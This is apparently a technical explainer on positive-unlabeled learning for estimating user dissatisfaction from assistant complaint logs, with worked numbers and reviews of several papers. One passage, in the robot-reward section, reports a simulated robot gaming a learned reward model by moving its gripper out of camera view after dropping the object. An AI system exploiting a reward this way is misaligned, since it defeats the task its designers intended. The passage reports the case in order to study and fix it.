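| | 2.5% of dissatisfied factual users complain | 10% complain | 25% complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of dissatisfied coding users complain | 45% | 30% | 27% |
| 25% complain | 30% | 15% | 12% |
| 50% complain | 25% | 10% | 7% |

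The true rate of 30% appears twice among the nine possibilities, once for the correct pair of label frequencies and once for a pair under which SCAR holds. Another of the nine is 12%, the result of applying the failed-code group's complaint rate to everyone.

Some conclusions hold over a wide range of values of c, and the operator can find them by working backward from a decision. Suppose the operator would hire people to review the assistant's answers if more than 20% of users were dissatisfied. With a complaint rate of 3%, more than 20% are dissatisfied whenever c is below 0.03 / 0.2 = 0.15. The operator then only needs a reason to believe that c is above or below 0.15, not an exact value. The ceiling of 0.1 for feedback buttons would settle the question if the operator counted only thumbs-down presses and had reason to think the ceiling applied to its own users.

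The same approach works for comparisons. If users complain in 5% of coding conversations and 1% of conversations of another kind, coding conversations dissatisfy a larger share of users unless dissatisfied coding users are at least five times as likely to complain as the other dissatisfied users. An operator who publishes this factor of five with the ranking lets readers judge whether such a large difference is plausible.

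## Training when every dissatisfied user is equally likely to complain

Suppose the operator settles on c = 0.1 and assumes SCAR. Under these assumptions, 2,500 coding users and 500 factual users in the two-topic log were dissatisfied, so α is 30%. The operator still doesn't know which users they were, but a classifier can help find them.

### Correcting the naive model's scores

The easiest method is to divide by c, as in the earlier discussion of SCAR. If the operator only wants to flag conversations, Bekker and Davis note that lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.5c, which is 5% here, is enough.

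If a program has a fixed threshold of 0.5, the operator can get the same flags by weighting each complaint by 1 − c/2 and each silent conversation by c/2 in training. At c = 0.1 the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, so a complaint counts 19 times as much as a silent conversation. The resulting model's scores are useful only for deciding which side of the threshold a conversation falls on, not as probabilities of dissatisfaction.

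Dividing by c works only if the scores are accurate probabilities. Elkan and Noto warn that many classifiers, including decision trees, naive Bayes and support vector machines, don't produce them. The usual remedy is to fit a second, one-dimensional model that converts the scores into probabilities. This conversion needs care when few dissatisfied users complain, because dividing by a small c magnifies errors. If c is 0.1, every error is multiplied by ten, so a naive score of 4% that should have been 3% gives an estimated chance of dissatisfaction of 40% instead of 30%.

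Elkan and Noto also compared two classifiers in the simulation they used to illustrate their estimate of c. They trained one on the true classes and the other to separate a fifth of the positives from everything else, then divided the second classifier's scores by the estimated c. The two boundaries were ellipses of clearly different sizes, but they nearly coincided where both classes had many points, so the classifiers would make similar decisions in practice.

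### Counting each silent conversation twice

Elkan and Noto's other method uses the naive model's scores to build a new training set:

1. Train a naive model, and call its score for a conversation p.
2. Put every complaint in the new training set as dissatisfied, with a weight of 1.
3. Put every silent conversation in twice. One copy is dissatisfied and has the weight w = ((1 − c) / c) × p / (1 − p). The other copy is satisfied and has the weight 1 − w.
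4. Train a new classifier on this set, using any method that accepts weights.

The weight w is the chance that a silent user was dissatisfied, from the formula given earlier for SCAR. Here is what it does to the two-topic log:

| | Coding | Factual |
|---|---|---|
| Naive score (p) | 5% | 1% |
| Weight of the dissatisfied copy (w) | 0.474 | 0.091 |
| Silent conversations | 4,750 | 4,950 |
| Total weight of the dissatisfied copies | 2,250 | 450 |
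| Total weight of the satisfied copies | 2,500 | 4,500 |

The dissatisfied copies have a total weight of 2,700. Adding the 300 complaints gives 3,000, which is the right number of dissatisfied users.

The operator can also use the weights to describe the satisfied users, although nobody in the log is known to be one. For example, 2,500 of the 7,000 satisfied users, or 36%, had asked for code. Elkan and Noto show that the same calculation works for the average of any quantity that depends on the features and the class, such as the length of a response that satisfied its user.

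The method fails visibly when a naive score exceeds c. At c = 0.1, a conversation with p = 12% gets w = 1.23, so its satisfied copy has a negative weight. A few such cases may be noise in the naive model, and the operator can cap w at 1. If there are many, c is probably too low or SCAR is false.

Elkan and Noto report that both of their methods did better on the protein records than the strongest earlier method, a support vector machine with separate penalties for errors on labeled and unlabeled examples.

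### Measuring errors without a satisfied example

In 2014 and 2015, Marthinus du Plessis, Gang Niu and Masashi Sugiyama showed how to train a classifier without first training a naive model. Their method changes the quantity that training minimizes.

Training normally adjusts a classifier until its average loss, a penalty for wrong or hesitant answers, is as low as possible. Let L₁ be the penalty for the classifier's answer if the user was dissatisfied, and L₀ the penalty for the same answer if the user was satisfied. If the operator knew D for every conversation, the average loss, which researchers call the risk, would be

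R = α × (average L₁ over dissatisfied users) + (1 − α) × (average L₀ over satisfied users).

Under SCAR, the users who complained are a random sample of the dissatisfied ones, so they can stand in for them in the first term. The second term is the difficult one because the log has no confirmed satisfied users. But everyone in the log is either satisfied or dissatisfied, so

average L₀ over everyone = α × (average L₀ over dissatisfied users) + (1 − α) × (average L₀ over satisfied users).

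The last part of this equation is the missing term. Moving the other part to the left-hand side, and again letting complaints stand in for dissatisfied users, gives

(1 − α) × (average L₀ over satisfied users) = average L₀ over everyone − α × (average L₀ over complaints).

The operator can calculate everything on the right-hand side. The full estimate is therefore

R = α × (average L₁ over complaints) + average L₀ over everyone − α × (average L₀ over complaints).

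Researchers call this estimate unbiased because, for any fixed classifier, it equals the true risk on average over many samples.

#### A worked case

Suppose a classifier flags 60% of complaints and 25% of all conversations. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the share of conversations the classifier gets wrong.

| | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied users it misses | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
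| Satisfied users it flags | 0.25 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.07 | 0.25 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.11 |
| Estimated error | 0.19 | 0.13 |

A log of 10,000 conversations with α = 0.3 has 3,000 dissatisfied users. The classifier flags 60% of them, or 1,800. It flags 2,500 conversations in all, so the other 700 belong to satisfied users.

If α were 0.6, 6,000 users would be dissatisfied, and the classifier would have to flag 3,600 of them under SCAR. It flags only 2,500 conversations, so α can't be 0.6 if SCAR holds. The upper bound on α from the previous section, the flagged share of the log divided by the flagged share of complaints, is 0.25 / 0.6, or about 0.42. An operator who checked only the total would miss the problem, because 0.13 looks better than 0.19.

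This check is reliable only on conversations that the operator kept out of training, and small samples can produce a slightly negative number by chance. The check also assumes SCAR. If SCAR doesn't hold, the classifier may flag far fewer than 60% of all dissatisfied users, and α could be 0.6 after all.

If the operator codes silence as satisfaction, the same classifier appears to have an error of 24.4%, because it misses 120 of the 300 complaints and flags 2,320 silent conversations. A classifier that never flags anything appears to have an error of only 3%. With α = 0.3, the corrected estimate of the error is 19% for the original classifier and 30% for the one that never flags anything.

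#### The same estimate as weights

Bekker and Davis show how to use the estimate to weight the conversations in a log. Each silent conversation counts as satisfied, with a weight of 1. Each complaint appears twice, once as dissatisfied with a weight of 1/c and once as satisfied with a weight of 1 − 1/c.

When c = 0.1, each complaint counts as a dissatisfied example with weight 10 and as a satisfied example with weight −9. Each complaint represents, on average, ten dissatisfied users, nine of whom kept quiet and are labeled satisfied in the training data. The weight of −9 cancels those nine wrong labels on average. With 300 complaints and 9,700 silent users, the total weight is 3,000 for dissatisfied users and 9,700 − 2,700 = 7,000 for satisfied users, which matches the true counts.

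A penalty that is always 0 or 1 gives training no hint about which small adjustment would help, so in practice the operator needs a smoother one. If L₁ and L₀ always add up to 1, the estimate simplifies to

R = 2α × (average L₁ over complaints) + average L₀ over everyone − α,

and an ordinary program that accepts weights can minimize it. The drawback is that training may settle on a solution that isn't the best one. The 2015 version avoids this for linear models by using other penalties, including the one that logistic regression uses.

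#### What the missing examples would be worth

An operator might wonder whether it would be better to pay people to confirm some satisfied users. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, describe a theoretical result that bears on this. Under mild conditions, PU learning is likely to beat ordinary training if

α / √(complaints) + 1 / √(all conversations) < (1 − α) / √(confirmed satisfied users).

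With 300 complaints, 10,000 conversations and α = 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.027. The right-hand side falls to that level at about 650 confirmed satisfied users. An operator who could confirm many more than that would probably do better with ordinary training on the complaints and the confirmed cases. The figure is rough because the result compares upper limits on each method's error and assumes that α is known. The result also doesn't apply to very flexible models.

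### Why flexible networks push the estimate below zero

The true risk can't be negative, but the estimate can. Consider a neural network that has memorized the 300 complaints. It flags exactly those conversations and nothing else. On the training data, it misses no complaints, so the first part of the estimate is zero. It flags 3% of all conversations and 100% of complaints, so the other part is

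0.03 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.27.

A perfect classifier, which flags all 3,000 dissatisfied users, would get an estimate of 0. The memorizing network gets a lower estimate, so training favors it even though it finds none of the 2,700 silent dissatisfied users. With some penalties, the estimate has no lower limit. For example, the penalty used in logistic regression is subtracted from the estimate, and it grows without bound as the network becomes more confident that a user who complained is dissatisfied.

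Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training models to tell even from odd handwritten digits in MNIST, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. The estimate never went below zero with a linear model, but with a small neural network it became negative and kept falling during training. The network at first classified new digits better than one trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits, but ended up worse.

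Their solution was to stop the impossible part of the estimate from counting as an improvement:

R = α × (average L₁ over complaints) + max{0, average L₀ over everyone − α × (average L₀ over complaints)}.

Researchers call this non-negative PU learning, or nnPU. Kiryo and colleagues' algorithm trains the network on small batches of examples and checks the second part for each batch. While that part is at or above zero, training proceeds as usual. If it falls below zero, the algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction, which raises it again and undoes some of the memorizing. On the digits, the network trained this way had the lowest final error of the three.

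The new estimate doesn't single out the right classifier, because the memorizing network now gets 0, the same as the perfect one. The reversed steps push the network toward flagging more of the log, but the formula doesn't determine which silent conversations it should flag. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, point out that PU learning in general encourages the classifier to put some proportion of the unlabeled examples in the labeled class, and that which ones it puts there depends on how it generalizes. A network that classifies conversations by topic instead of response quality can flag the right number of users and still pick the wrong ones.

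#### The experiments of 2017

Kiryo and colleagues then trained deeper networks on four datasets, each with 1,000 labeled examples. The last column shows the share of the labeled class that had a label, calculated from the sizes they give.

| Dataset | Training examples | Class prior (α) | Label frequency (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | 0.49 | 3.4% |
| epsilon (numerical data) | 400,000 | 0.50 | 0.5% |
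| 20News (newsgroup posts) | 11,314 | 0.44 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 0.40 | 5% |

The unbiased estimate led to overfitting. The non-negative version fixed this, and it did better than ordinary training on three of the datasets and about equally well on 20News. The comparison favored PU learning because Kiryo and colleagues gave ordinary training only about 250 to 560 negative examples, a number they chose with the theoretical result above in mind.

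The label frequencies were as low as those an operator might face, so a low c alone doesn't make the method fail. Other conditions were easier than in a complaint log, because SCAR held by construction and telling a truck from a horse is much easier than telling a satisfied user from a dissatisfied one.

Kiryo and colleagues also tested the method with wrong values of α, from 20% below the true value to 20% above it. Underestimates did more harm than overestimates. On three of the datasets, a value 10% or 20% too high did at least as well as the true one, probably because a higher α triggers the reversed steps more often, which further limits overfitting. An operator who is unsure of c might therefore lean toward a slightly lower c, and so a slightly higher α. But the experiments covered only small errors. If the true α were 30%, the values tested would run from 24% to 36%, while the log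 in the example is compatible with anything from 3% to 60%.

### A log is one sample, but many programs expect two

The formulas above average L₀ over everyone, including the users who complained. Many implementations estimate that average from a separate random sample of all conversations, which they expect the operator to supply. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the two-sample setting, another name for the case-control scenario. A log, however, is a single sample that the operator has split into complaints and silence.

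A two-sample program treats the unlabeled set as a sample of all users. If the operator loads only the silent conversations, dissatisfied users are underrepresented, because those who complained are excluded. In the example with α = 0.3 and c = 0.1, 27.8% of silent users are dissatisfied, compared with 30% of all users.

This small difference has little effect. The classifier from the worked case flags 23.9% of silent conversations and 25% of all conversations, so the estimated share of satisfied users it flags changes from 0.07 to 0.06.

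The damage is much greater when most dissatisfied users complain. Under the broadest coding rule for the *UXBench* signals, 40.8% of sessions contained a complaint, and c was 0.82 on the assumption that half of the users were dissatisfied. Suppose a classifier flags 60% of the dissatisfied users and 10% of the satisfied ones, which is 35% of all sessions. The correct calculation is

0.35 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.05.

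Among silent sessions, the classifier flags only 17.8%, because most of the dissatisfied users have been removed. The program then calculates

0.178 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.12.

An operator who saw this number would reject the correct value of α. The non-negative method would keep reversing its steps until the classifier flagged more silent users or fewer complaints, and either change would make the classifier worse.

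#### The correction

Wang and colleagues' solution is to put the complaints back. The program gets the 300 complaints as its labeled set and all 10,000 conversations as its unlabeled set, so each complaint appears in both. If the program doesn't allow this, the operator can get the same result by changing the formula to

R = α × (average L₁ over complaints) − α(1 − c) × (average L₀ over complaints) + (1 − αc) × (average L₀ over silent conversations).

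In either case, complaints have to keep their natural share of the log. If a program fills each batch with equal numbers of complaints and silences, then combines them to represent everyone, complaints will make up half of the combined sample instead of the correct 3%.

Wang and colleagues tested the correction in a benchmark of 17 PU methods. They created PU data by hiding labels in fully labeled datasets, and chose settings for each method without using confirmed negatives. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly. The two CIFAR-10 columns use different definitions of the positive class, and ImageNette is another collection of photographs.

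| | CIFAR-10, first definition | CIFAR-10, second definition | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased risk, no correction | 80.2 | 66.2 | 71.1 |
| Unbiased risk, corrected | 85.9 | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Non-negative risk, no correction | 82.0 | 74.3 | 75.6 |
| Non-negative risk, corrected | 85.5 | 77.7 | 76.5 |
| Best result of any method | 87.1 | 79.1 | 78.8 |

The correction helps in every column. Without it, accuracy fell as labeled examples increased, although more labels should make the task easier. The drop fits the explanation above, because each new label removes another positive from the unlabeled set.

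The correction appears to help the non-negative method mainly by improving its decision threshold, which affects accuracy. The method's AUC, which measures only ranking, was slightly lower with the correction in all three columns. An operator who only wants to rank conversations may therefore gain little from correcting the non-negative method, though the correction did improve the unbiased method's AUC.

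Once corrected, the unbiased risk did about as well as the non-negative one, which seems to contradict the 2017 results. The likely reason is that Wang and colleagues saved each network at several points in training and kept the version that did best on held-out data, which would often be one from before the overfitting became serious.

No method won on every dataset and measure, and the two oldest in the table came within four percentage points of the best. This is reassuring for an operator who would rather use a simple method. But the datasets are all images or tabular data, so the benchmark doesn't show how these methods rank on conversations.

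### Rewards for robots

Researchers have used PU learning to train reward models for simulated robots. In that work, the labeled class is success, because the labeled examples are expert demonstrations. The unlabeled examples are attempts that may have succeeded or failed.

Xu and Denil started from generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a classifier to tell an expert's behavior from a robot's and gives the robot a higher reward the more its behavior resembles the expert's. This works at first, when the robot fails at everything. As the robot improves, some of its attempts succeed, but training still labels every attempt a failure. The classifier can then separate the robot's successes from the expert's only by irrelevant details, such as the lighting in the images. Treating every unlabeled attempt as a failure is the same mistake as treating every silent user as satisfied,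 with the classes reversed.

Xu and Denil instead treated the robot's attempts as unlabeled and used the non-negative method. They tested this on three tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking one cube on another. Walking was easy for every method. On lifting, the PU version nearly matched the expert and learned faster than the standard method. On stacking, it fell short of the expert but beat the standard method by a wide margin.

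During the lifting task, the standard classifier continued to recognize the demonstrations it had trained on, but recognized fewer and fewer demonstrations it had not seen. The PU classifier recognized both kinds throughout, and labeled more of the robot's attempts successful as the robot improved.

The same paper uses PU learning to detect when a reward model is unreliable. Xu and Denil trained a reward model on situations with known rewards, then let the robot learn from the model's scores. In the lifting task, the robot learned to move its gripper out of the camera's view, where the model gave a high reward even after the robot had dropped the object. They then trained a PU classifier to recognize situations like those in the reward model's training data and set the reward to zero everywhere else. With this addition, the robot did about as well at lifting as one trained on the true reward.

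Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, came closer to an operator's situation because their robots learned entirely from stored data. For each of four tasks with a robot arm, they had 8,000 recorded episodes. They gave each successful episode a 1-in-16 chance of becoming a demonstration and treated the rest as unlabeled, so SCAR held for whole episodes. They then trained a reward model, used it to score all the recordings, and trained the robot on the scores. These are the average total rewards on two of the tasks:

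| | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model; all unlabeled data gets a reward of 0 | 58 | 208 |
| Reward model trained with unlabeled data as failures | 173 | 232 |
| Reward model trained with PU learning | 214 | 257 |
| True rewards | 312 | 300 |

PU learning did better than the naive reward model in both tasks, but still fell well short of the true rewards, especially on Slide. On one of the other two tasks, the naive model did no worse.

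The formula requires the share of successes, and neither team estimated it. Żołna and colleagues set it to 0.5 throughout as a tuning choice. They report that about 25% of the episodes were successful, although the number of demonstrations they drew suggests a share between roughly 32% and 60%, depending on the task. Xu and Denil also kept the share fixed, although they acknowledged that the true share rises as the robot improves. When they varied it on the lifting task, 0.5 worked best. The classifier labeled nearly everything a failure when the value was low and nearly everything a success when it was high.

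Xu and Denil could find that value because they worked in simulation, where they could try several shares and measure how well the robot lifted the object each time. An operator can also train models with several values of α, but the log doesn't contain the true rewards needed to tell which model is best.

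## Training when the chance of a complaint depends on the conversation

The methods in the previous section give every complaint the same weight. This is a mistake in the two-topic log as originally described, because 25% of users dissatisfied with a coding answer complain, but only 2.5% of those dissatisfied with a factual answer do. Each coding complaint therefore represents four dissatisfied users, while each factual complaint represents forty.

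*AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) gives a formula for the resulting distortion. A topic's share of complaints equals its share of dissatisfied users multiplied by e(x)/c. In this log, a third of dissatisfied users are coding users, and their e(x)/c is 0.25/0.1 = 2.5, so five in six complaints are about code. An operator who knows e(x) can reverse the distortion.

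### Weighting each complaint by its propensity

Bekker and colleagues replace c with e(x) in the weights used under SCAR. Each complaint then counts as dissatisfied with weight 1/e(x) and as satisfied with weight 1 − 1/e(x).

| | Coding | Factual |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 250 | 50 |
| Complaint propensity, e(x) | 25% | 2.5% |
| Weight of a complaint as dissatisfied | 4 | 40 |
| Weight of a complaint as satisfied | −3 | −39 |
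| Total dissatisfied weight | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total satisfied weight, including silences | 4,000 | 3,000 |

The totals match the true number of users in each group.

The weights also give the right risk on average for any fixed classifier. To see why, take one user, and let L₁ and L₀ again be the penalties for the classifier's answer if the user was dissatisfied or satisfied. A satisfied user never complains, so the conversation contributes L₀, which is correct. A dissatisfied user complains with probability e and stays silent otherwise, so the expected contribution is

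e × [(1/e) L₁ + (1 − 1/e) L₀] + (1 − e) L₀

 = L₁ + (e − 1) L₀ + (1 − e) L₀

 = L₁.

This is also correct. Averaging over all users gives the true risk, so the estimate is unbiased.

#### When the propensity is wrong

Suppose the operator uses an estimate ê instead of the true e. The expected contribution of a dissatisfied user is then (e/ê) L₁ + (1 − e/ê) L₀, which differs from the correct value by

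(e/ê − 1) × (L₁ − L₀).

Satisfied users add no error, because they never complain and the operator never uses their propensity. For dissatisfied users, the error depends on the ratio of the true propensity to the estimate, so a small absolute mistake in the estimate can cause a large error when few people complain. The error is largest when the classifier is confident, because L₁ and L₀ are then furthest apart.

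| Assumed propensity for factual users | Weight of each complaint | Estimated dissatisfied factual users |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 80 | 4,000 |
| 2.5% (true) | 40 | 2,000 |
| 3.75% | 26.7 | 1,333 |

Guessing the chance of a complaint 1.25 percentage points too low adds 2,000 users to the estimated number who are dissatisfied, while guessing 1.25 points too high removes only 667. Bekker and colleagues also expect underestimates to do more harm, because they make the model overestimate how common dissatisfaction is.

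#### Fifty complaints that stand for 2,000 users

Even with the correct propensities, the estimated number of dissatisfied factual users is imprecise. If 2,000 of them are dissatisfied and each complains with probability 0.025, the number of complaints has a variance of 2,000 × 0.025 × 0.975 = 48.75 and a standard deviation of about 7. Each complaint has a weight of 40, so the estimate of 2,000 has a standard error of about 280 and a 95% interval of roughly 1,450 to 2,550. The estimate of 1,000 dissatisfied coding users has a standard error of only 55.

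Bekker and colleagues give a formula for how far the estimated risk can differ from the true risk, but it contains no term for e and appears to be wrong. With 10,000 conversations and penalties between 0 and 1, the formula limits the error to 0.014 with 95% probability. For a classifier that never flags anything, the true risk in this log is 0.30 and the standard error of the weighted estimate is about 0.028, so the error exceeds that limit more often than not. The proof uses the range of the original penalties, but it needs the range of the weighted ones, which can be 1/e times as wide.

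Large weights also make a classifier sensitive to chance. If three of the 50 factual complaints happen to concern sports when one would be typical, the model trains as if 120 sports users were dissatisfied instead of 40. A flexible network can also memorize the 50 complaints, as under SCAR, and with a weight of −39, doing so reduces the training loss by more without improving predictions on new conversations.

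The operator can reduce part of the error by surveying users in each topic. Suppose 400 randomly chosen factual users answer a survey and 160, or 40%, say they were dissatisfied. Dividing the log's complaint rate of 1% by 40% gives a propensity of 2.5%. The weights then add up to 40% of 5,000 users regardless of the number of complaints, so the standard error comes only from the survey and falls to about 120. But the operator still has only 50 complaints from which to learn which factual answers disappoint people.

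### Why complaints alone don't reveal the propensity

Without a survey, the operator has to estimate two unknown functions, the dissatisfaction rate and the complaint propensity, from complaints whose probability depends only on the product of the two. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026), which connects PU learning with survival analysis, points out that doubling one function and halving the other leaves the fit unchanged. Swapping the two functions also leaves it unchanged.

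Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data*, note that one of these equally good solutions is the naive model, which sets the propensity to 1 everywhere and attributes every difference in complaint rates to dissatisfaction. They also show that three of the assumptions that make c estimable under SCAR (the entirely dissatisfied subgroup, its looser version and irreducibility) are no longer enough when the propensity can be any function of the features.

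#### Using fewer features for the propensity

A common remedy is to assume that the propensity depends on only some of the features that predict dissatisfaction. In the two-topic log, for example, the operator might assume that it depends on the topic but not on whether the code ran. When the code failed, 25% of users complained, compared with 3.3% in other coding conversations. If all dissatisfied coding users are equally likely to complain, the difference must come from dissatisfaction, so users whose code failed were about 7.7 times as likely to be dissatisfied.

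This restriction resolves only part of the ambiguity, although *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* describes it as resolving the ambiguity. The dissatisfaction rates could be 100% and 13% with a propensity of 25%, or 50% and 6.5% with a propensity of 50%. Both pairs have the right ratio and produce the same complaints. To choose between them, the operator needs a further assumption, such as that everyone whose code failed was dissatisfied. Bekker and colleagues acknowledge this and require one of the usual SCAR assumptions in addition to the restriction.

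The restriction is also harder to justify for complaints than in many other applications. Bekker and colleagues consider it realistic when the person who assigns the labels can't see or interpret some features. For example, a doctor may diagnose a patient before a test result arrives, and that result can still help a model predict the disease. But dissatisfaction is the user's own reaction, so a flaw the user doesn't notice affects neither the dissatisfaction nor the complaint. A serious failure is likely to make both more likely. The operator has to find features that affect how many users are dissatisfied without affecting how readily the dissatisfied ones complain.

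#### Splitting the log into groups

If the features that affect the propensity have only a few possible values, the operator can split the log by those values. The propensity is constant within each group, so any SCAR method can estimate it there. In their 2018 paper on SAR, Bekker and Davis explain that this works if every group contains some cases that certainly belong to the labeled class. For example, if the labeled class is commercial web pages, every group might contain pages with a "buy" button, which identifies them as commercial.

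For factual questions, the equivalent might be an answer that cut off after a few words. Suppose the log contains 200 of these, all 200 users were dissatisfied, and five complained. This gives the correct propensity of 2.5%, but with only five complaints, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%. Dividing the 50 complaints about answers to factual questions by these limits gives estimates ranging from about 870 dissatisfied users to more than the 5,000 users who asked factual questions.

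More features make the groups smaller. Ten yes-or-no features create 1,024 groups, so a log of 10,000 conversations would average about ten conversations per group, and most groups would have no complaints. A continuous feature such as response length can't define groups unless the operator first divides it into ranges. Separate models also make no use of data from similar groups, which probably behave in similar ways.

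Bekker and Davis measured this loss on collections of newsgroup posts in which three words determined the propensity, giving eight groups. They scored classifiers by F1, which combines the share of the labeled class that a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Separate models for the eight groups made the correct assumption about the propensity but scored only 0.36 to 0.43. A single model that wrongly assumed SCAR scored 0.56 to 0.66.

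### Estimating dissatisfaction and propensity together

To avoid splitting the data, Bekker and Davis developed SAR-EM, which trains two models on the whole log. One predicts dissatisfaction from all the features, and the other predicts the propensity from the smaller set. "EM" stands for expectation–maximization, a standard procedure that alternates between guessing missing values and retraining models on the guesses. These are the steps in the later version by Bekker and colleagues:

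1. Train a naive model, balancing complaints and silences, and use its scores as a first guess at each silent user's chance of having been dissatisfied.
2. Train a first propensity model using those guesses.
3. Update the guesses. A user who complained has a chance of 1. A silent user has a chance of f(1 − e) / (1 − fe), where f is the current dissatisfaction rate for that kind of conversation and e is the current propensity.
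4. Retrain the dissatisfaction model on two copies of each silent conversation, as in Elkan and Noto's method, with the guessed chance as the weight of the dissatisfied copy.
5. Retrain the propensity model to predict complaint or silence, giving each conversation its guessed chance of dissatisfaction as a weight.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until both the fit and the propensities stop changing.

Step 3 treats silence differently in the two topics. With the true rates, the chance that a coding user was dissatisfied falls from 20% to 15.8% once the operator knows the user was silent. For a factual user, it falls only from 40% to 39.4%, because dissatisfied factual users rarely complain.

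When several solutions fit equally well, the procedure's result depends on its starting values. Suppose topic is the only feature and both models use it. If the operator starts from a dissatisfaction rate of 10% and a propensity of 10% for factual questions, step 3 gives each silent user who asked a factual question a 9.1% chance of being dissatisfied. The 4,950 silent users then count as 450 dissatisfied ones, and adding the 50 who complained gives 500, or 10% again. Starting from 40% and 2.5% also leaves both estimates unchanged. In general, once the dissatisfaction rate f times the propensity e equals the complaint rate, the update returns the same f, because fe + f(1 − e) = f.

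Fewer solutions fit when the propensity has separate features. The form of the models can rule out more, since logistic regression can't represent every pair of functions. The 2018 version of SAR-EM also multiplied every propensity by 0.9 in step 3 to move the models away from the naive solution. This favors lower propensities, but the log contains no information about how much to lower them.

Bekker and colleagues also warn about data in which the classes overlap, as they do in conversations. When a model's own predictions fill in the missing labels, the model appears to make no errors if it calls everyone dissatisfied. They therefore advise using SAR-EM's final propensities to train a new classifier with the weights from the start of this section.

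#### How well SAR-EM works

In the newsgroup experiments, SAR-EM's F1 was between 0.64 and 0.80, about the same as when Bekker and Davis gave it the true propensities (0.63 to 0.82). A classifier trained on the true classes scored 0.67 to 0.89.

Bekker and colleagues then ran a broader test on eight datasets that included text, images and patient records. They added four artificial yes-or-no features to each dataset and used either two or four of them to set the propensity, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. They split each dataset randomly into training and test data five times and hid labels five times in each split, giving 25 runs per dataset. SAR-EM ranked examples significantly better overall than the naive model or SCAR methods that estimated α with KM2 or TIcE. Using four features instead of two made no consistent difference.

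The naive model sometimes did better than the SCAR methods. Bekker and colleagues explain that a SCAR method is designed to put the right share of examples in the labeled class, so if it chooses the wrong ones, it produces both false positives and false negatives. In the two-topic log, a naive model that flags nothing makes 3,000 errors, because it misses every dissatisfied user. A SCAR method given an α of 30% might flag 3,000 coding conversations, since complaints are most common there. About 600 of these flags would be correct. The method would wrongly flag 2,400 satisfied users and miss 2,400 dissatisfied ones, for a total of 4,800 errors.

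The estimated propensities had a mean squared error below 0.1 on every dataset except one about mushrooms. That threshold is easy to meet, because always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.09 when the true values lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Bekker and colleagues also report that the errors were often close to zero, which is better evidence that the method works.

In two other ways, the test was much easier than learning from a complaint log. SAR-EM received the exact list of features that determined the propensity, whereas an operator would have to guess it. No propensity was below 0.2, so each labeled example stood for at most five members of its class, while a complaint about a factual answer stands for forty. The results may not carry over to an operator whose users complain this rarely.

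### Assuming that the ranking is correct

Some methods avoid estimating propensities by assuming that a higher complaint rate always means a higher dissatisfaction rate. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias* (Kato, Teshima and Honda, 2019) makes this assumption, which is slightly more general than the probabilistic-gap assumption that the propensity itself rises with dissatisfaction. For example, the propensity could fall from 20% where 40% of users are dissatisfied to 15% where 80% are. The complaint rates would still be in the right order, at 8% and 12%.

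Under this assumption, the naive model ranks conversations correctly, and an operator who knows α can flag the highest-scoring conversations until a share α of the log is flagged. The operator needs only α instead of a propensity for every conversation. But the assumption is false in the two-topic log, where an operator with the correct α would still make the 4,800 errors in the example above.

Even a correct ranking isn't enough to determine the propensities. Gerych and colleagues prove this by taking roots of the complaint rate. If 1% of users asking factual questions and 5% of users asking coding questions complain, square roots give dissatisfaction rates of 10% and 22%, and propensities of 10% and 22% as well. Fourth roots give dissatisfaction rates of 32% and 47%, and propensities of about 3% and 11%. Both solutions rank coding above factual questions and reproduce the complaint rates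 exactly.

### Two cases in which the propensity can be recovered

Gerych and colleagues went on to find two sets of assumptions strong enough to determine the propensity.

The first assumption is that the classes are separable, meaning that the features fully determine the class. The complaint rate then equals the propensity wherever complaints occur. This suits photographs, where the pixels usually determine whether an object is present. In the two-topic log, with topic as the only feature, the assumption would make the propensities 5% and 1%, and the weights would count all 10,000 users as dissatisfied.

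The second assumption allows the classes to overlap but requires the propensity, e(x), to be proportional to the chance of dissatisfaction, p(x). If e(x) = k × p(x), the complaint rate is e(x) × p(x), or k × p(x)². The method also assumes that at least one kind of conversation dissatisfies every user, so k is the highest complaint rate in the log. The operator can then find p(x) by dividing the complaint rate by k and taking the square root.

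Here is the result for the two-topic log if the operator also records whether the code ran, which makes k equal to 25%.

| | Complaint rate | Estimated dissatisfied users | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that failed to run | 25% | 400 | 400 |
| Other coding conversations | 3.3% | 1,661 | 600 |
| Factual questions | 1% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| All | 3% | 3,061 | 3,000 |

The total is almost right, but only because two errors happen to offset each other. The estimate is about twice the true number for coding and half the true number for factual questions, so an operator who relied on these estimates would work on the wrong problem.

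Gerych and colleagues tested both methods on data with hidden labels, including a set of Yelp reviews. When they made the propensity proportional to the class probability, the method designed for this case had an average error of 0.04, compared with 0.09 for SAR-EM. When they assigned random propensities between 0.1 and 0.9 to 20 groups of examples, the method for fully determined classes had an error of 0.15, compared with 0.21 for SAR-EM. These errors may be tolerable when the propensity is 0.5, but even the smallest exceeds the propensity of a factual user in the example.

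On census data with overlapping classes, classifiers trained with propensities from the first method were wrong 75% of the time, compared with 25% for the second. One would expect an error rate of about 75% from a classifier that put nearly every example in the labeled class, which is how the first method fails in the two-topic log.

### Learning from copied answers

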